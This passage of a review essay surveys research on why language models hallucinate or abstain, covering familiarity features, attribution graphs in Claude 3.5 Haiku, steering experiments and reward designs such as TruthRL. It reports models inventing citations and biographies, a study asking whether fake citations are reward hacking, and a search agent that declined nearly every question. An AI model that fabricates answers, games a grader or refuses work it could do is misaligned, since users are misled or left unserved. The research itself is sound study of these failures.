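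Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to known names, and steering with the known-entity feature increased their attention to unknown ones. An unfamiliar name may therefore both make the model more likely to abstain and weaken its retrieval of attributes. The evidence for weaker retrieval is less strong in the larger Gemma model, where Ferrando and colleagues compared the top two unknown-entity features with ten random features. The top-ranked feature lowered attention significantly more than the random feature in only one of the ten comparisons, while the second-ranked feature did so in nine.

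A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer, so the researchers also looked for a later signal, just before the response begins. For this they used an older chat model, Gemma 2B, and considered only questions it had answered. One feature tended to be more active before wrong answers. In ordinary text, it is active on reports of undisclosed or unsettled facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. When a right answer is compared with a wrong one, the feature is more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time. The signal Nguyen and colleagues found for unanswerable questions was similarly imperfect.

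### Attribution graphs

Steering shows that a feature can change a response, but not the steps in between. Lindsey and colleagues tried to trace those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using diagrams they call attribution graphs.

To make the graph, the researchers first trained a more interpretable stand-in for parts of the model. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and a block of neurons that processes each token separately. The stand-in replaces the neurons with 30 million features across all layers. For a given prompt, the researchers copy the original model's attention patterns and add correction terms wherever the stand-in differs from the original. They can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. The graph shows features as points and their effects as arrows. After removing minor features and effects, the researchers group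 related features by hand under a common label, such as "can't answer".

Nobody can interpret the correction terms, so they are gaps in the explanation. The graphs also copy the attention patterns, so they can't show why a head attends to one token rather than another. If familiarity also works by changing attention, as it seems to in Gemma, the graphs won't show that part of the process.

A graph describes the stand-in, not Claude itself, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on Claude. Some of the resulting changes inside the model follow automatically from how the interventions work, so the researchers put most weight on changes in the response. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter. They describe these cases as existence proofs, which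 show that a mechanism operates in some contexts but not how common it is.

### Four names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, features related to sport push Claude towards naming one, but "can't answer" features push it more strongly towards an apology. These receive input from features that are active in any conversation between a human and the assistant, so Claude abstains by default, and something has to suppress that default before it can answer. The "can't answer" features also receive input from unknown-name features, which seem to be active by default too, since a generic feature for first names helps activate them.

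When the prompt names Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate known-entity features and a related group that Lindsey and colleagues label "known answer". These inhibit the "can't answer" features, which are weak or inactive in this prompt. The Jordan features also promote the answer "Basketball", as does a general path that promotes the names of sports.

The other two cases involve academic papers. When asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, Claude declined to do so without checking. The graph resembled the one for Batkin, with two unknown-name features contributing to the abstention and none of the known-answer features active. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the known-answer and known-entity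 features from the Jordan prompt were active, but more weakly than for Jordan.

Lindsey and colleagues propose that Claude recognised Karpathy's name, and that this suppressed the abstention even though Claude couldn't recall any of his papers. Once it was committed to answering, a well-known paper on deep learning was a reasonable guess for a deep learning researcher. They tested the circuit by raising and lowering the features:

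| Question | Normal response | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Abstains | Raise known-answer and known-entity features | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Lower known-answer features | Sometimes gives words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Raise unknown-name features | Apparently not enough to make it abstain |
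| A paper by Batson | Abstains | Raise known-answer features | Hallucinates, with a stronger effect at higher settings |
| A paper by Karpathy | Names a paper he didn't write | Lower known-answer and known-entity features substantially | "Can't answer" features become more active, and it eventually abstains |

Four of the five results match the circuit's predictions. The exception is the attempt to make Claude treat Jordan's name as unknown. If unknown-name features promote abstention, raising their activity should have made Claude decline. Perhaps Jordan's own features continued to suppress the "can't answer" features, but the experiment doesn't show whether they did. Lindsey and colleagues also had to set features well above their normal activity to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

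The Karpathy result matters most for the circuit account because it concerns a hallucination that arose without any intervention. It shows that Claude could have abstained on this question, and that the known-answer features can affect whether it does. It is weaker evidence that those features caused the error, because lowering their activity also disrupted the correct answer about Jordan. The same intervention might therefore make Claude decline many questions, including ones it can answer. The published study has only one natural hallucination. A more direct test would take many recognised names and check whether the features are more active when Claude hallucinates than when it abstains.

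The label "known answer" may overstate what the feature tracks. If it tracked whether Claude could name a paper by a given person, it should have been inactive for Karpathy. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the circuit reflects deeper knowledge of what the model knows or only a guess based on how familiar the name is. Their explanation of the Karpathy error depends on the circuit responding to familiarity, at least in that case.

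### Familiarity in other models and in Polish

Later work has found signals of familiarity in a wider range of models. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied twelve assistant models from four families. Bielik and PLLuM have extra training on Polish text, while Gemma 4 and Qwen3 are general multilingual models. The study used the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, along with 240 invented names.

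Brzezinka trained a probe instead of using autoencoders. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity at the last token of a question, before the response begins. In the largest model of each family, it ranked a real name above an invented one between 86% and 93% of the time. Part of this may come from spelling, since a classifier given only the letters reached 79%. In the Polish-adapted models, the probe's score also rose with views of the entity's Wikipedia page. The rank correlation averaged between 0.28 and 0.57 in those models and was at most 0.11 in the others. Familiarity can apparently be a matter of degree, which fits the weaker activity that Lindsey and colleagues saw for Karpathy.

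The signal also persisted when the language changed. Brzezinka switched every part of the question except the names between Polish and English in the Bielik and Gemma models, and probes trained on one language kept at least 96% of their score on the other. For names that weren't in the probe's training data, they kept 98% to 100% in Bielik but only 74% to 93% in Gemma. Because the names stayed the same, this is evidence about the wording of the question rather than about translation.

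The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models never abstained in 1,600 answers each, although their internal activity differed between real and invented names. Qwen3-14B answered correctly only 16% of the time even for the 10% of entities with the most page views. The circuit in Claude can't explain these hallucinations, because it works by suppressing a tendency to abstain, and these models showed no such tendency on these questions. They seem to lack the link between familiarity and abstention.

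Only Gemma-4-12B abstained, and familiarity didn't fully determine when it did. It declined 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real people, depending on their occupation, and 3% of the time when asked about cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a policy of caution about biographies in addition to the familiarity signal.

He then steered this model with a familiarity direction, the difference between its average activity on well-known names and on unfamiliar ones. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised abstentions on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" lowered abstentions on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model produced fluent made-up biographies instead. Random directions of the same size never led to an abstention in Polish and often reduced the output to nonsense, so the effect wasn't simply a result of disturbing the model.

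This replicates the main steering result of Ferrando and colleagues in a newer model and another language, with larger effects when steering toward hallucination. But the experiment is small, with 42 athletes in each group, and Brzezinka tested the direction on the same athletes he used to build it. He also applied it at every token, including those in the response. As he points out, the experiment shows that the direction is powerful, but not that the model's own familiarity signal normally controls whether it abstains.

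The decision to decline may happen in a separate stage closer to the output. Among well-known athletes, those Gemma-4-12B declined to describe tended to have low familiarity scores. Among obscure and invented athletes, the scores in the middle layers barely predicted which ones it would decline to describe, while activity in the late layers predicted this almost perfectly. Steering away from abstention in a late layer cut the rate of declining for these athletes from 73% to 36%, but steering towards it had no effect for well-known ones. This looks roughly like the arrangement in Claude, where recognition feeds into a separate decision about whether to answer, although Brzezinka didn't trace the connections.

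### Whether models use the features that steer them

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied four models with between 1 billion and 9 billion parameters and found a direction that separated fake names from real ones perfectly. Steering along it barely changed the models' behaviour, and where it had an effect it made fabrication worse. They attribute this to a mechanism that copies the name into the output and outweighs the signal that the name is fake. A different direction controlled refusals but detected fake names poorly. Turning the first direction 15 degrees towards the second raised one measure of refusal from 13% to 60%.

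This is hard to reconcile with Brzezinka's results. His familiarity and refusal directions were also almost at right angles, but the familiarity direction completely controlled abstention. The two studies used different models and defined their directions differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement. In any case, a direction that detects unfamiliar names perfectly may still have little influence on what the model does with them.

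Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether a feature might control a behaviour under steering but play little role in ordinary use. They used the two features that Ferrando and colleagues had published for the smaller Gemma model, and the original findings held up. On 800 entities from the original test set, the known-entity feature ranked known and unknown names correctly 87% of the time and the unknown-entity feature 75% of the time. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstentions on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. This is less than the original "almost 100%", but Che and Li used the weakest steering setting in the published range and had a language model judge the responses instead of searching for stock phrases.

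Che and Li then set the unknown-entity feature to chosen values at the last token of the name. With a high but natural value, above that of about 95% of unedited prompts, abstentions rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. With the value that the published steering reaches, which is higher than on any unedited prompt, abstentions rose by 12 points. This is less than the 46 points from the published method, partly because Che and Li changed only one token.

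In a second test, Che and Li matched 148 questions about known entities with 148 about unknown ones and swapped the features' natural values between them. The model abstained 28 percentage points more often on the unknown ones. If the unknown-entity feature causes this difference, copying its value from an unknown name to a known one should make the model abstain about as often as it does for the unknown name. Copying it reproduced 12% of the difference, and copying the known-entity feature reproduced 5%. Copying in the opposite direction removed 7% of the difference for the unknown-entity feature and 20% for the known-entity feature. None of these effects was clearly distinguishable from zero, though with so few pairs the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

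The same method detects strong effects elsewhere. In Pythia, a small model, a set of 147 features for matching verbs to singular or plural subjects reproduced about 95% of the natural difference. In Gemma, setting a direction for refusing instructions to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points. The method alone is therefore unlikely to explain the weak results for the two entity features.

Che and Li also used entities with two names, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free*, which some people call BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs, the model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name than with the rare one. Copying all of the model's activity at the last token of the common name into the question with the rare name recovered nearly the whole gain, but copying the known-entity feature alone recovered none of it. The activity at that token therefore includes something that helps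 the model recall the facts, but the known-entity feature doesn't carry it.

Perhaps familiarity matters but a single feature captures too little of it. To check, Che and Li repeated the swaps with a broader direction, the average difference in activity between known and unknown names:

| Model | Difference reproduced by copying "unknown" values to known names | Difference removed by copying "known" values to unknown names |
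|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |

In Llama, setting this direction to a naturally occurring value is almost enough to make the model abstain, but removing the direction has little effect, possibly because other parts of the network carry the same information. In Gemma, removing it has a large effect, but adding it isn't enough to cause abstention. Both results support the claim that familiarity influences abstention, but they make a single on/off switch unlikely. Caio Vicentino's replication in Qwen, which Che and Li cite, is also discouraging about single features. Steering one didn't improve calibration, and disabling several at once increased hallucination.

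These experiments bear only indirectly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its circuit consists of groups of features, and a group can carry information that no single member does, as with the verb features in Pythia. But Lindsey and colleagues also relied on interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity. The known-answer features were less active for Karpathy than for Jordan, and the circuit account is right only if this natural level was enough to suppress an abstention. Claude abstains when those features are greatly reduced, which is compatible with the account but doesn't establish how much they contributed to the original mistake.

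## Do models guess more when guessing is rewarded?

The incentive account predicts how training should change abstention, whichever internal features govern it. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model identically, except that one reward treats "I don't know" as no better than a wrong answer and the other treats it as better. The first copy should abstain less and make more errors. Researchers have run experiments close to this one on small models. Most of the other evidence is weaker because it compares models that differ in several ways besides the reward.

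### Finished models and their predecessors

The SimpleQA comparison that Kalai and colleagues published is the weaker kind of evidence. OpenAI's o4-mini abstained far less often than gpt-5-thinking-mini and gave about as many right answers. If the two models know roughly the same facts, o4-mini's 51 extra answers per hundred questions included 2 right and 49 wrong, a success rate of about 4%. But the comparison doesn't explain why o4-mini guesses more, because the models come from different generations and their data, rewards and other training could all differ.

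Before-and-after comparisons, such as OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4, at least keep the base model fixed. Those plots show that calibration worsened after reinforcement learning. But GPT-4's post-training changed many things at once, and the plots cover the model's probabilities for multiple-choice options, which users don't see. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites later research in which models trained on human feedback were better calibrated when they stated their confidence in words than when it was measured by such probabilities. A model could therefore do badly on such a plot and still be able to tell a user roughly how sure it is.

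### Invented citations before and after post-training

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used openly available models whose developers released a saved copy (checkpoint) after each stage of training. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. An invented citation looks as good as a real one to a grader who doesn't look it up, so a reward based on appearances could favour inventing citations. Naboulsi publicly registered his hypotheses and analysis methods before querying any model.

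His 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. In each field, 100 questions concern well-known works, 100 concern real but obscure works, and 100 have no correct citation. The twelve checkpoints come from three model families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family has a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses), one after preference training, and a final version. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, which produced 43,200 responses.

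For obscure works, the estimated share of responses with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. Part of this increase occurred because the final models cited works more often. The OLMo 2 base model cited something in 5.3% of its responses, and the final version did so in 76.3%.

The timing of the rise also fits poorly with a reward-based explanation. Across all the questions, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times the base level after supervised fine-tuning, and about 17 times that level after each of the two later stages. Most of the increase therefore came before the stages that use preferences or rewards. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate examples, and if the examples nearly always give an answer, imitation alone could make the model do the same.

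Naboulsi's clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. Asking for at least two citations raised fabrication in the post-trained models by 39.5 percentage points, to 73.7%, but lowered it in the base models by 8.3 points, to 0.8%. Length alone doesn't explain the increase, because asking the post-trained models for a long answer without mentioning sources led to 28.4 points less fabrication than asking for citations.

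When he added three more checkpoints, the gap was still 41.5 points, but not all base models showed the drop. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B fabricated in 47.8% of its responses without the request and in 71.7% with it. He has no explanation for this increase.

Post-trained models also follow instructions better than base models. A model that complies with a request for sources but can't check them will invent some, even if training never rewarded it for doing so. Naboulsi acknowledges that his design can't separate this explanation from reward hacking. The number of citations also matters, because a response counts as fabricated if even one of its citations is fake. Across fifteen checkpoints, asking for sources multiplied the odds of fabrication by a factor 6.75 times as large in post-trained models as in base models. After he adjusted for the number of citations, that ratio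 fell to 2.28.

One of his registered predictions failed. He expected fabrication to rise most steeply over training for obscure works, where an honest answer exists but the model has probably not memorised it, so the incentive to invent one should be strongest. With twelve checkpoints, the rise for obscure works was statistically indistinguishable from the rise for well-known ones. With fifteen, it was if anything slightly less steep. The larger set had an 83% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had registered, before correction for multiple tests, so the result counts against the idea that post-trained models fabricate selectively when they are unsure. It fits better with a general tendency to supply citations.

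To see what a grader would reward if it could not check whether cited works exist, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features such as the number and format of citations. It preferred the final OLMo 2 model's responses to the base model's 86% of the time. When both responses had the same number of citations, the figure was 52%, and nearly all of those comparisons were ties. A reward that counted citations would therefore have favoured the models that fabricate more, but the study contains no evidence that the models' developers used one.

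He also looked for an internal sign of fabrication in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. A probe trained on the model's activity during some citations ranked a fabricated citation above a real one about 89% of the time on new questions. A probe for the difficulty of the question scored 52%, so the first probe was probably not just detecting hard questions. A third probe, trained to separate true from false statements in general, scored 43% on citations, no better than chance. The model's activity therefore differs between real and fabricated citations, but Naboulsi stresses that this doesn't show that the model knows which are fake. He had planned to use a 70-billion-parameter model but lacked the budget, so he ran the probe on a compressed copy of the smaller one.

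The fabrication rates are rough. A language model with web access judged the citations that databases couldn't confirm, and Naboulsi alone labelled the 150 citations used to check its judgments. By his labels, 78% of the citations the model called fabricated were fabricated, and it caught 78% of the fabrications. Partway through the work, the model became stricter and stayed that way, with the share of citations it called fabricated rising from 37% to 49%. This drift didn't differ detectably between training stages, so the comparison between stages is more reliable than the individual percentages. His verdict on whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because he never changed a reward.

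### Training on problems that have no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, themselves trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A right answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned nothing. Every prompt included the instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

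After this training, all four models abstained less often on questions that can't be answered. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, went from abstaining on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems to abstaining on 8%. This is better evidence than the GPT-4 plots because the reward is known and the training did little besides optimize for it.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that OpenAI's o3-mini had written to have no definite answer. On these, a model earned a point only if it abstained. In one altered problem, somebody erases a number from a set of consecutive positive integers, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original problem specifies that the set begins with 1, which makes the erased number 7. Without that condition, 21 and 37 are also possible. A model with the standard training assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37, while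 one trained on the mixed problems responded "I don't know".

The table compares standard training with the mixed training. GSM8K is a set of answerable school mathematics problems.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable word problems | Abstained on unanswerable factual questions | Right on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
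| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. The mixed training lowered accuracy on harder mathematics tests by 0 to 10 points. Since unanswerable questions have no right answer to learn, all the improvement on them comes from abstention.

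However, Shi and colleagues changed the problems and kept the scoring rule, so answering "I don't know" to an answerable problem still earned nothing, just like a wrong answer. Their remedy therefore rewards a model for noticing that a question is defective, but a model that recognised that a question about Kalai's birthday isn't defective would still do better to guess. The high abstention rates on factual questions are also hard to interpret, because the answerable tests were all mathematical or scientific. A model that abstains on 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also abstain on many that it could answer, and Shi and colleagues didn't test for this.

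### Paying for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues did change the scoring rule. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with either of two rewards. The first was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the second, the model also had to state its confidence q as a number between 0 and 1, and the reward subtracted the squared gap between q and the outcome:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, this is highest when q equals p, and among answers given with accurate confidence, the one most likely to be right earns the most on average. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. An answer with a 40% chance earns at most 0.16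 on average.

With a logarithmic penalty, which is also common in forecasting, the model would gain by giving deliberately wrong answers. An answer with an even chance of being right, labelled 50%, would score about −0.19, while an answer that the model knows to be wrong, labelled 0%, would score 0.

The researchers trained the models on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They also tested the models on six other sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

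| Training | Right, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Right, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse on the other datasets. It improved calibration on HotpotQA, but only because the model got more answers right, so the improvement doesn't count against the incentive account. The model got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and its calibration error was 0.37, which is what we would expect if it claimed to be certain of nearly every answer. On the other datasets, it got 46% wrong and its calibration error was 0.46. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

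The confidence reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 points. It didn't reduce the number of wrong answers there, but the model labelled many of them as doubtful. Whether that counts as less hallucination depends on whether a false answer with a stated confidence of 10% is still presented as fact. The reward also never makes abstention the best policy, because a blind guess at Kalai's birthday, with its low confidence stated accurately, still earns very slightly more than zero.

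Part of the gap could be due to lack of practice, since the researchers asked the model with the correctness reward to state its confidence only during testing. The reward evidently made far more difference than the prompt. Prompting this model to analyse its uncertainty first lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the other model had an error of 0.09 without any such analysis.

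### Changing only the value of "I don't know"

The closest match to the experiment with two copies of a model is in *TruthRL*, by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark, using two rewards that differ only in how they treat abstention. Under both rewards, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. An abstention earns −1 under the binary reward and 0 under the ternary reward. The ternary reward is the scoring rule Kalai and colleagues propose, with a confidence target of 0.5.

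The training method samples several responses to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose two of eight responses are right, four are wrong and two abstain. Under the binary reward, the average is −0.5, and abstentions and wrong answers fall equally far below it, so training makes both less likely. Under the ternary reward, the average is −0.25. Abstentions score above it, so training makes them more likely.

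If none of the eight responses is right, the binary reward scores them all equally, so it doesn't favor guessing over abstaining. It therefore directly discourages abstaining only on questions where a guess sometimes succeeds. The effect seems to spread to questions the model can't answer. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the binary reward gave wrong answers nearly every time, while the one trained with the ternary reward abstained on 84.5%.

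The next table gives averages over four sets of questions that the models answered from memory. The abstention figures are 100% minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama | Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama | Ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
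| Qwen | Binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen | Ternary reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The results match the incentive account's prediction. With the binary reward, abstention nearly disappeared and errors rose by 9 or 10 points. With the ternary reward, errors fell far below their original level. The models didn't gain knowledge, as they gave slightly fewer right answers than before training. Compared with the binary reward, the ternary reward lowered Llama's right answers by 5.7 points and its wrong answers by 42.8 points, or about seven and a half fewer errors for each right answer lost. For Qwen, the ratio was nearly six to one.

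The results were less uniform when the models could consult retrieved documents. The binary reward still removed almost all abstention, but it raised Qwen's error rate. It lowered Llama's, because Llama became much better at finding answers in the documents. Wei and colleagues' headline result, a fall in hallucination from 43.5% to 19.4%, also comes from a test with documents. Llama's correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6% in that test, which accounts for about a third of the fall, and abstention accounts for the rest.

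On questions that ask the model to compare two named things, such as which is larger, the model improved mostly by answering more of them correctly. Errors fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. So a drop in errors doesn't always mean the model has become more cautious, at least when it has documents to read.

Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5. With the two main rewards, this gives four settings for Llama on CRAG with documents. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right is above the value in the second column.

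| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstention rises and errors fall each time the reward for abstaining increases. The loss of right answers also fits the theory fairly well. When the reward rose from −1 to −0.5, right answers fell by 2.6 points and abstention rose by 15.2 points, so about 17% of the newly withheld answers would have been right. The theory predicts between 0% and 25%. From −0.5 to 0, the share was 13%, below the predicted 25% to 50%. From 0 to 0.5, it was about 63%, within the predicted 50% to 75%. These are rough estimates, since each row comes from a separate training run and the runs may differ in what the model can answer. Still, if the model had only become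 more likely to abstain in general, there would be no reason to expect shares this close to the thresholds.

Training without a reward can also remove abstention. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the models on correct answers alone, without reinforcement learning, Llama never abstained, and its right answers from memory fell from 32.1% to 24.8%. This supports the suspicion that imitation caused much of the early rise in Naboulsi's study. Fine-tuning on "I don't know" for questions that the model had failed in 256 attempts lowered errors to 33.5% but also lowered right answers to 19.9%, a much worse trade-off than the ternary reward produced.

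### Developers and the benchmarks they don't train on

After surveying public benchmarks, Kalai and colleagues write that optimising models for them may "foster hallucinations". One objection is that developers don't normally train on those benchmarks, and many try to keep test questions out of their training data. If so, a model is never rewarded during training for guessing on Humanity's Last Exam, and it can't have learned to guess from that test's scoring rule.

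The experiments address part of this objection by showing that a model can learn to guess on a test without training on it. Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, and the binary reward also removed nearly all abstention on three other sets of questions. Shi and colleagues trained only on mathematics, and the models then abstained less on unanswerable factual questions. A developer's own training problems are enough to teach guessing if they use the same scoring rule as the benchmarks. According to Damani and colleagues, almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning uses binary rewards for correctness.

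But that reply gives benchmarks a smaller role. If the training reward removes abstention, a new scoring rule for public tests will help only if developers copy it in their rewards or use the new scores to choose between models. The second route is at least plausible. An accuracy leaderboard would rank the Llama model trained with the ternary reward below the one trained with the binary reward, and even below the original model, although it makes less than half as many errors as either.

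It is also unclear what rewards developers used to train commercial assistants. Reinforcement learning for reasoning is only one part of post-training, and other parts use human preferences, which needn't treat an abstention as a failure. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, training on human feedback changed average error rates by less than 5 points in either direction. The reward experiments also used models with at most 8 billion parameters and questions with short, checkable answers. They are strong evidence that a binary reward can make a model stop abstaining. But attributing guessing in today's large assistants to such rewards means assuming that their developers used similar rewards and did too little elsewhere in training to offset them.

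## Does training teach a model what it does not know, or only whether to say so?

A reward for abstaining can make a model abstain more often, but this helps only if the model abstains on the questions it can't answer. It can do that only if its internal activity differs between those questions and the ones it can answer. Suppose a model has no such difference and would get 37% of its answers right. If right answers earn 1 point, wrong answers lose 1 and abstentions earn 0, answering earns −0.26 points on average, so the best policy is to abstain on everything. If the model would get 60% right, the best policy is to answer everything.

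*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a search agent (a language model that looks things up before it answers) trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, with a small fixed reward of 0.05 for declining to answer. The agent declined 99.9% of the time. An agent that rarely succeeds early in training can earn more by declining, so it may stop trying before it learns which questions it can answer.

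Kalai and colleagues' proposed remedy therefore needs an internal signal of ignorance, and the circuit findings are a natural place to look for one. If pretraining already supplies this signal, post-training only has to connect it to the response; otherwise, post-training has to create it.

### Signals that exist before post-training

Lindsey and colleagues use both explanations. They write that the pretraining objective "incentivizes models to guess", and they treat the "can't answer" circuit as fine-tuning's remedy for guessing. On that view, the false answer about Karpathy's paper is a failure of the remedy rather than the original problem. But their graphs come from the finished Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they can't show which parts of the circuit fine-tuning added.

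Google released both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2, so Ferrando and colleagues could study both. They found their known-entity and unknown-entity features in the base model, using autoencoders trained on that model's activity on pretraining text. The same features also changed how often the chat model abstained. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning taught the chat model to abstain by reusing a mechanism the base model already had.

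They give good evidence that the base model's activity separates familiar from unfamiliar names. One might expect this from pretraining, since predicting the text after a famous name often requires specific facts, while a generic continuation is the best a model can do for a name it has never seen.

The claim about reuse is less secure. Steering shows that the chat model responds to a direction from the base model, but fine-tuning might have built abstention mainly on something else. The chat model did abstain less after the researchers removed the unknown-entity direction from its weights, which supports reuse. But Che and Li found that natural values of that feature had little effect. A more direct test would follow the model through fine-tuning to see whether abstention comes to depend on the familiarity signal.

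In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models at different stages of training, mainly versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They computed a "truthfulness direction" by subtracting a model's average activity on false statements, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", from its average activity on true ones. A probe built from the base Llama model and one built from the assistant model were about equally accurate at classifying statements using the assistant's activity, differing by no more than 4 percentage points on any of six sets of statements. The base model's direction was also about as effective as the assistant's own at flipping the assistant's true-or-false verdicts.

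The direction for refusing harmful requests changed much more. The assistant refused every harmless request when Du and colleagues added its own refusal direction, but only 8% when they added the base model's. Removing its own direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's reduced them only to 95%.

The experiments leave open whether pretraining teaches a model what is true and post-training teaches it when to decline. The truthfulness experiments gave the model complete statements to judge, mostly about well-known facts. A model that reliably rejects "Seattle is in France" may have no signal about a birthday it has never encountered. The other experiment concerned harmful requests, and a model could use a different mechanism to abstain when it lacks an answer.

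Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found evidence that the mechanisms overlap. They gave Qwen3-4B pairs of questions that differed only in one phrase. One pair asked who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*, an invented book. Other pairs contrasted ambiguous questions with clear ones, and harmful requests with harmless ones. From 64 pairs of each type, they computed a direction for each reason to abstain.

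Adding or subtracting one of these directions in the middle layers changed abstention for the other reasons too, while random directions had no effect. Perhaps unfamiliar names, ambiguity and harmful requests all trigger a shared mechanism for declining. But the researchers measured activity at the end of each question, where the directions may already reflect the coming refusal, which alone could explain the overlap.

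### Neurons that predict hallucinations

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated more directly when a sign of hallucination appears in training. They studied individual neurons in the blocks that process each token separately. To find neurons linked to hallucination, they sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its block's output while the model produced the words of the answer.

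Finally, they trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from these contributions, with a penalty for using many neurons. It typically kept fewer than one neuron in a thousand. The table compares these neurons with an equal number chosen at random, on trivia and on questions about invented things, such as who manufactures a medicine that doesn't exist.

| Model | Trivia, selected neurons | Trivia, random neurons | Invented things, selected neurons | Invented things, random neurons |
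|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78% | 62% | 91% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81% | 61% | 87% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77% | 62% | 72% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% | 65% | 96% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 56% | 43% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 68% | 97% | 70% |

The selected neurons predict errors fairly well, with one striking exception. In Llama 3.1 8B, they did worse than random neurons on invented things.

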